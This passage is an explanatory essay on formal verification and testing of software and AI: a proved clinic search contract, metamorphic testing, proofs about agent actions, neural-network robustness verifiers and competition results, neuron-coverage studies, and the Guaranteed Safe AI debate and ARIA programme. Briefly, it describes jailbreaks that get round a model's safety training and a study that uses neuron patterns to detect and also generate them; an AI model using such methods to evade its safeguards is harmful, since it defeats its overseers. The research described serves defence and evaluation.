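      out := out + [db[i]];
    }
  }
}
```

`Contains` is an ordinary text search. The list of results starts empty, and each pass adds only a record that belongs to the user, so the rule holds for any number of patients and records. Dafny also proves that `db[i]` never reads outside the list. This requires no written contract, because memory safety means the same thing for every program.

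The `ensures` line is weaker than it looks. Suppose a later edit drops the ownership test and relabels each match before returning it:

`out := out + [db[i].(owner := user)];`

Dafny accepts this version because every returned record now has the right owner, but the patient reads a stranger's notes. The contract also needs the condition `r in db`, which requires each result to be a record exactly as the database stores it.

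Even the corrected contract accepts a page that never finds anything or ignores the search word, so the proof doesn't show that the page is useful. This omission is less serious than it sounds, because patients will complain about an empty page on the first day, while a leak may go unnoticed for years.

The guarantee also depends on the login code that supplies `user`. If the agent later adds an export button that reads the database directly, the proof of `Search` doesn't cover the export. Someone still has to choose the rule. For example, this contract forbids a parent from seeing a child's record, even though the parent may need to.

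### Comparing runs when nobody knows the right answer

Suppose the page also displays "3 of 17 matches are yours". The contract allows this, because the results contain no other patient's record. But a patient who searches for a neighbour's name together with a disease learns from the total whether such a record exists. To rule this out, the clinic needs a condition on two runs, the non-interference that processor designers use:

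```
if db1 and db2 hold the same records for this user:
    page(user, word, db1) = page(user, word, db2)
```

Here `page` stands for everything the patient sees. The condition forbids both the total and the relabelled copies. It still allows the empty page and doesn't cover how long the search takes.

A tester can use the same condition without proving it, by running a search, adding a record for some other patient, and running the search again. Testers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*. It states how the outputs of several runs must relate, so it can serve as an oracle when nobody knows what any single output should be. Two more relations suit this page:

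- Every result for "flu vaccine" must also appear among the results for "flu".
- After the clinic adds a record containing "flu" to the patient's file, a search for "flu" must return it.

The second relation exposes the empty page. A page that lists its results in a useless order passes them all.

The clinic could also have two agents write the page separately and send both versions the same searches. When the results differ, one version has a bug or the request was ambiguous, for instance about capital letters. Matching results are weaker evidence, because both versions may lack the same protection.

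### Rules for an agent's actions

The clinic's next agent might send reminders and move appointments. Nobody can list every good plan it could make, but its actions pass through a narrow interface. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving that actions passing through this interface follow certain rules. Each action has a type and arguments, such as `send_message(patient, text)`, and a rule can refer to these and to the state of the system. For example, the agent may send a patient's details only to that patient. Once proved, the rule holds whatever the agent's language model proposes, even if someone has tricked the model.

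The rule can't guarantee that a reminder is true or that moving the appointment was a good idea. How much it can guarantee depends on the interface. An action like `run_command(text)` puts everything into one string, which leaves little for the rule to check. The proof also applies to a model of the program, not the running Python.

*Containment Verification* also reports a vacuous pass. The verifier accepted a specification and three further checks passed, even though nothing was monitoring the running system's safety. The suggested remedy is to check that the situations the rules cover can occur, as a cover statement does for hardware.

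### Proving that a classifier keeps its answer

The models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights, and nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a cat" to check the trained network against.

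Researchers therefore prove a relation between runs, called *local robustness*. It requires that small changes to an image x never change the network's answer:

```
for every image x' in which each value differs from x by at most ε:
    class(x') = class(x)
```

A network that misclassifies a cat as a dog may still be provably robust, meaning that it gives the same wrong label when the image changes slightly. Testing can't cover every such change. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and if each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images to try.

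Verifiers instead push the whole set of inputs through the network at once. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, one neuron, and a connection that carries x past the neuron:

```
h = ReLU(x)
m = h − x + 0.2
```

The network keeps its answer as long as the margin m is above 0. The crudest method tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each value. Since h lies between 0 and 1, and −x between −1 and 1, this gives a range of −0.8 to 2.2 for m. The bound is loose because the method treats h and x as unrelated.

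A *zonotope* keeps the connection by writing each value as a sum of the inputs and some error terms. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes as a good trade-off between efficiency and expressiveness. Weighted sums pass through exactly. Where a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the verifier replaces the ReLU with a straight line and adds an error term e, between −1 and 1, that is large enough to cover the difference:

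```
h =  0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e
m = −0.5x + 0.45 + 0.25e
```

Now m lies between −0.3 and 1.2, which is a tighter range but still doesn't prove that m is positive. The verifier then splits the problem at the neuron. If x is at least 0, h equals x and m is 0.2. If x is at most 0, h is 0 and m is 0.2 − x, which is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust on this range.

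Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check. The general problem is NP-hard, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness. If such a tool proves a property, the property holds, but the tool may fail to prove some properties that also hold.

### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen tools on networks of very different sizes.

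| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer when each value changes by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after small changes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

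The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent) by a proof or a counterexample, but people had chosen the problems with the tools in mind. The transformers, for example, have only two or three layers, label about 60 percent of images correctly, and use a simpler form of normalisation than usual. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems are easier than that size suggests because they change only a single pixel.

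Training a network for provable robustness also lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one network trained this way labelled 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 percent against changes of up to 2/255 per value. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2 percent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5 percent against changes of that size. None of these proofs covers rotated images or partly hidden objects.

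The verifiers themselves produce errors. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote counterexamples. Vibecheck, which finished second, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8.

Usually nobody knows the right answer to a competition problem beforehand, so the organisers compare the tools' answers. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. They can't check a claimed proof this way, so the tools' trusted base is large. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

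Even the counterexamples caused problems, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. An input very close to the boundary can violate the property in one calculation and satisfy it in the other. The organisers fixed one software version as the reference, so the verdicts are repeatable, but the two kinds of arithmetic can still give different results.

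Some of the newest problems resemble the relations for the clinic's page. A revised input format lets a property refer to several networks or to several runs of one network. The competition included rules that a larger input must give a larger output, as users would expect from a network that estimates database sizes.

### From images to language models

The competition's only text benchmark shows that these methods are far from being able to verify a chatbot. Its networks have about 4,000 parameters and sort sentences into two classes, for instance by whether someone is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers collected paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing the paraphrases' numbers, and asked for a proof that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A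 paraphrase that nobody collected may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

Text also lacks the small, continuous changes that make robustness easy to define. A verifier could instead check a property on every input up to a certain length, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. It argues that practical verification needs a set of inputs whose structure a tool can exploit, such as a simple grammar.

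Researchers can prove facts about parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified bounds on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words, in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The main tests used five text samples and their immediate surroundings. Bounds on these layers do not limit what the model writes.

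### Neuron coverage

Since proof reaches so little of a large network, researchers have also tried to adapt coverage. Line coverage is useless here, because almost any input runs all the code that evaluates the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed *neuron coverage* instead:

```
                  neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test
neuron coverage = ----------------------------------------------------------------
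                                      all neurons
```

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that DeepXplore took several networks trained for the same task and searched for inputs that made them disagree and also raised neuron coverage. The disagreement served as the oracle. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary test sets leave much of a network unexplored.

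However, full coverage can take very few tests. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100 percent neuron coverage, and reports that faulty behaviour remained. Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold, which helps explain the gap between these results. In the one-neuron network above, with a threshold of 0, the single test x = 1 achieves full coverage, although it leaves all negative inputs untested.

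*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several later, finer measures. *k-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's output range on the training data into k bands and counts the bands that the tests reach. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside that range. But a finer measure is not necessarily a better guide to quality, and *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage had only a limited correlation with robustness.

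Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven such measures on language models of up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They added noise to test sentences and compared the versions that made the model answer wrongly with those that did not. The versions that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the others, too little to suggest that coverage tracks errors. Most of the new coverage apparently came from the inputs being unusual, whether or not they caused a mistake.

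The measures were better at detecting variety in the tests. Coverage rose in 26 of 33 configurations when the tests were more spread out, and in 30 of 33 when the categories were better balanced. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more inputs that fooled the model, by 4.56 percent according to the paper's abstract and 3.35 percent according to its introduction. Ren and colleagues doubt that this gain justifies the computation required for models this large.

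An earlier study, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), reported more encouraging results. It found that ordinary questions and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, activate neurons in significantly different patterns. It proposes using the difference to detect jailbreaks as they arrive, to decide which tests to run first, and to generate new jailbreaks. The detector could be useful, but a difference between two known groups of prompts doesn't establish that a test set with high coverage has found most of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks also tend to be unusual text, so Ren and colleagues' result raises the question of how much of the difference is due to novelty alone.

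Neuron coverage also lacks the main practical benefit of functional coverage in hardware, which is that engineers can use a gap to decide which test to write. A neuron that has never fired doesn't correspond to any situation an engineer could name.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to avoid analysing the network at all, and to prove something about the effects of its output. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

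- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

An AI system might, for example, decide how long to leave a reservoir's inlet open. In the world model, the water can rise by anything from 0 to 2 centimetres a minute, and the specification is that the level never exceeds 100 centimetres. With the water at 60 centimetres, the verifier accepts a proposal to open the inlet for 20 minutes and rejects one for 21. The check doesn't depend on how the AI system arrived at either proposal.

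The world model deliberately includes rates that may never occur, so that the proof covers every rate that does occur. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a conservative over-approximation and stress that the world model need not be complete. But if a storm makes the water rise by 3 centimetres a minute, the reservoir can reach 120 during an opening the verifier approved. If hydrologists can show that this happens in at most one opening in 10,000, the guarantee becomes a limit on probability.

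In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, physicist Max Tegmark argues that governments should ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as they do with drugs. Tegmark also describes a way to obtain proofs about what a network has learned. Researchers used an automated method to extract the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and write it in Python, then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. However, addition has a complete specification, which most uses of a language model lack.

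### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal tools on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but those tools guaranteed nothing about the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of it.

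Dickson's main example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. Predicting exactly what a new virus does would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting state would be just as hard. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says such proofs would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

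Social harm may be even harder to rule out, because the specification is missing as well as the world model. Dickson asks how a verifier could establish that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone. The reader might post the answer, put it in a speech or send it to a stranger, and even a true statement can mislead when quoted out of context.

One reply is that the critics attack a stronger claim than the paper makes. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme described below, points out that a specification may allow a small probability of harm, so nobody has to promise a failure rate of zero. This answers the charge that the paper promises perfection, but someone still has to estimate the probability. Rainfall records can provide an estimate for a reservoir, whereas no comparable records exist for viruses that nobody has made.

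A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. This is much more promising, because engineers can specify a program that rejects every sequence on a list and prove that it does, much as with the clinic's search. But a dangerous sequence missing from the list still gets through, so the proof no longer covers harm in general.

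Over-approximation was supposed to close that gap, and it draws the sharpest disagreement. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A world model that allows a reader any reaction to a message would be sound, but some reaction is always harmful, so the verifier would have to reject every message. Excluding some reactions would require a justification that psychology doesn't provide. Another commenter calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible".

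The defence partly avoids this problem by barring people from talking directly to the most capable systems. People would receive only outputs that a verifier can check, such as a schedule for a power grid. The same critic asks what fraction of economically valuable work could take that form, which seems the right question.

The sceptics' other objection, that a real guarantee would make run-time monitoring pointless, is weaker because a guarantee depends on the world model. The reservoir's operators would want to know at once if the water started rising faster than the model allows.

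Both sides largely agree about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. One commenter considers software security the part of the plan most worth saving.

### What the funded work has shown

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In April 2025, nine teams were set to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees in safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under such guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

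ARIA has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to tools for modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected, which made a dedicated team to train specialised ones seem much less valuable. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), current director Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now funding eight projects with £22 million.

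These decisions don't settle the argument about world models, because ARIA attributed them to the speed of AI progress and the wide release of capable models, not to a failed attempt to model a physical system. But the programme has moved to the area where the critics already expected proof to work. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall, whose specification concerns the data on a network, not its users.

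The physical projects have produced groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing tools with companies. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams intend to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages in which people and AI systems could write world models and specifications. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes no AI system in physical use with a quantitative guarantee. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

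Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds work on helping people examine specifications and on deciding whose view of acceptable risk they should contain. The clinic makes a smaller decision of this kind when it settles whether a parent may read a teenager's record.
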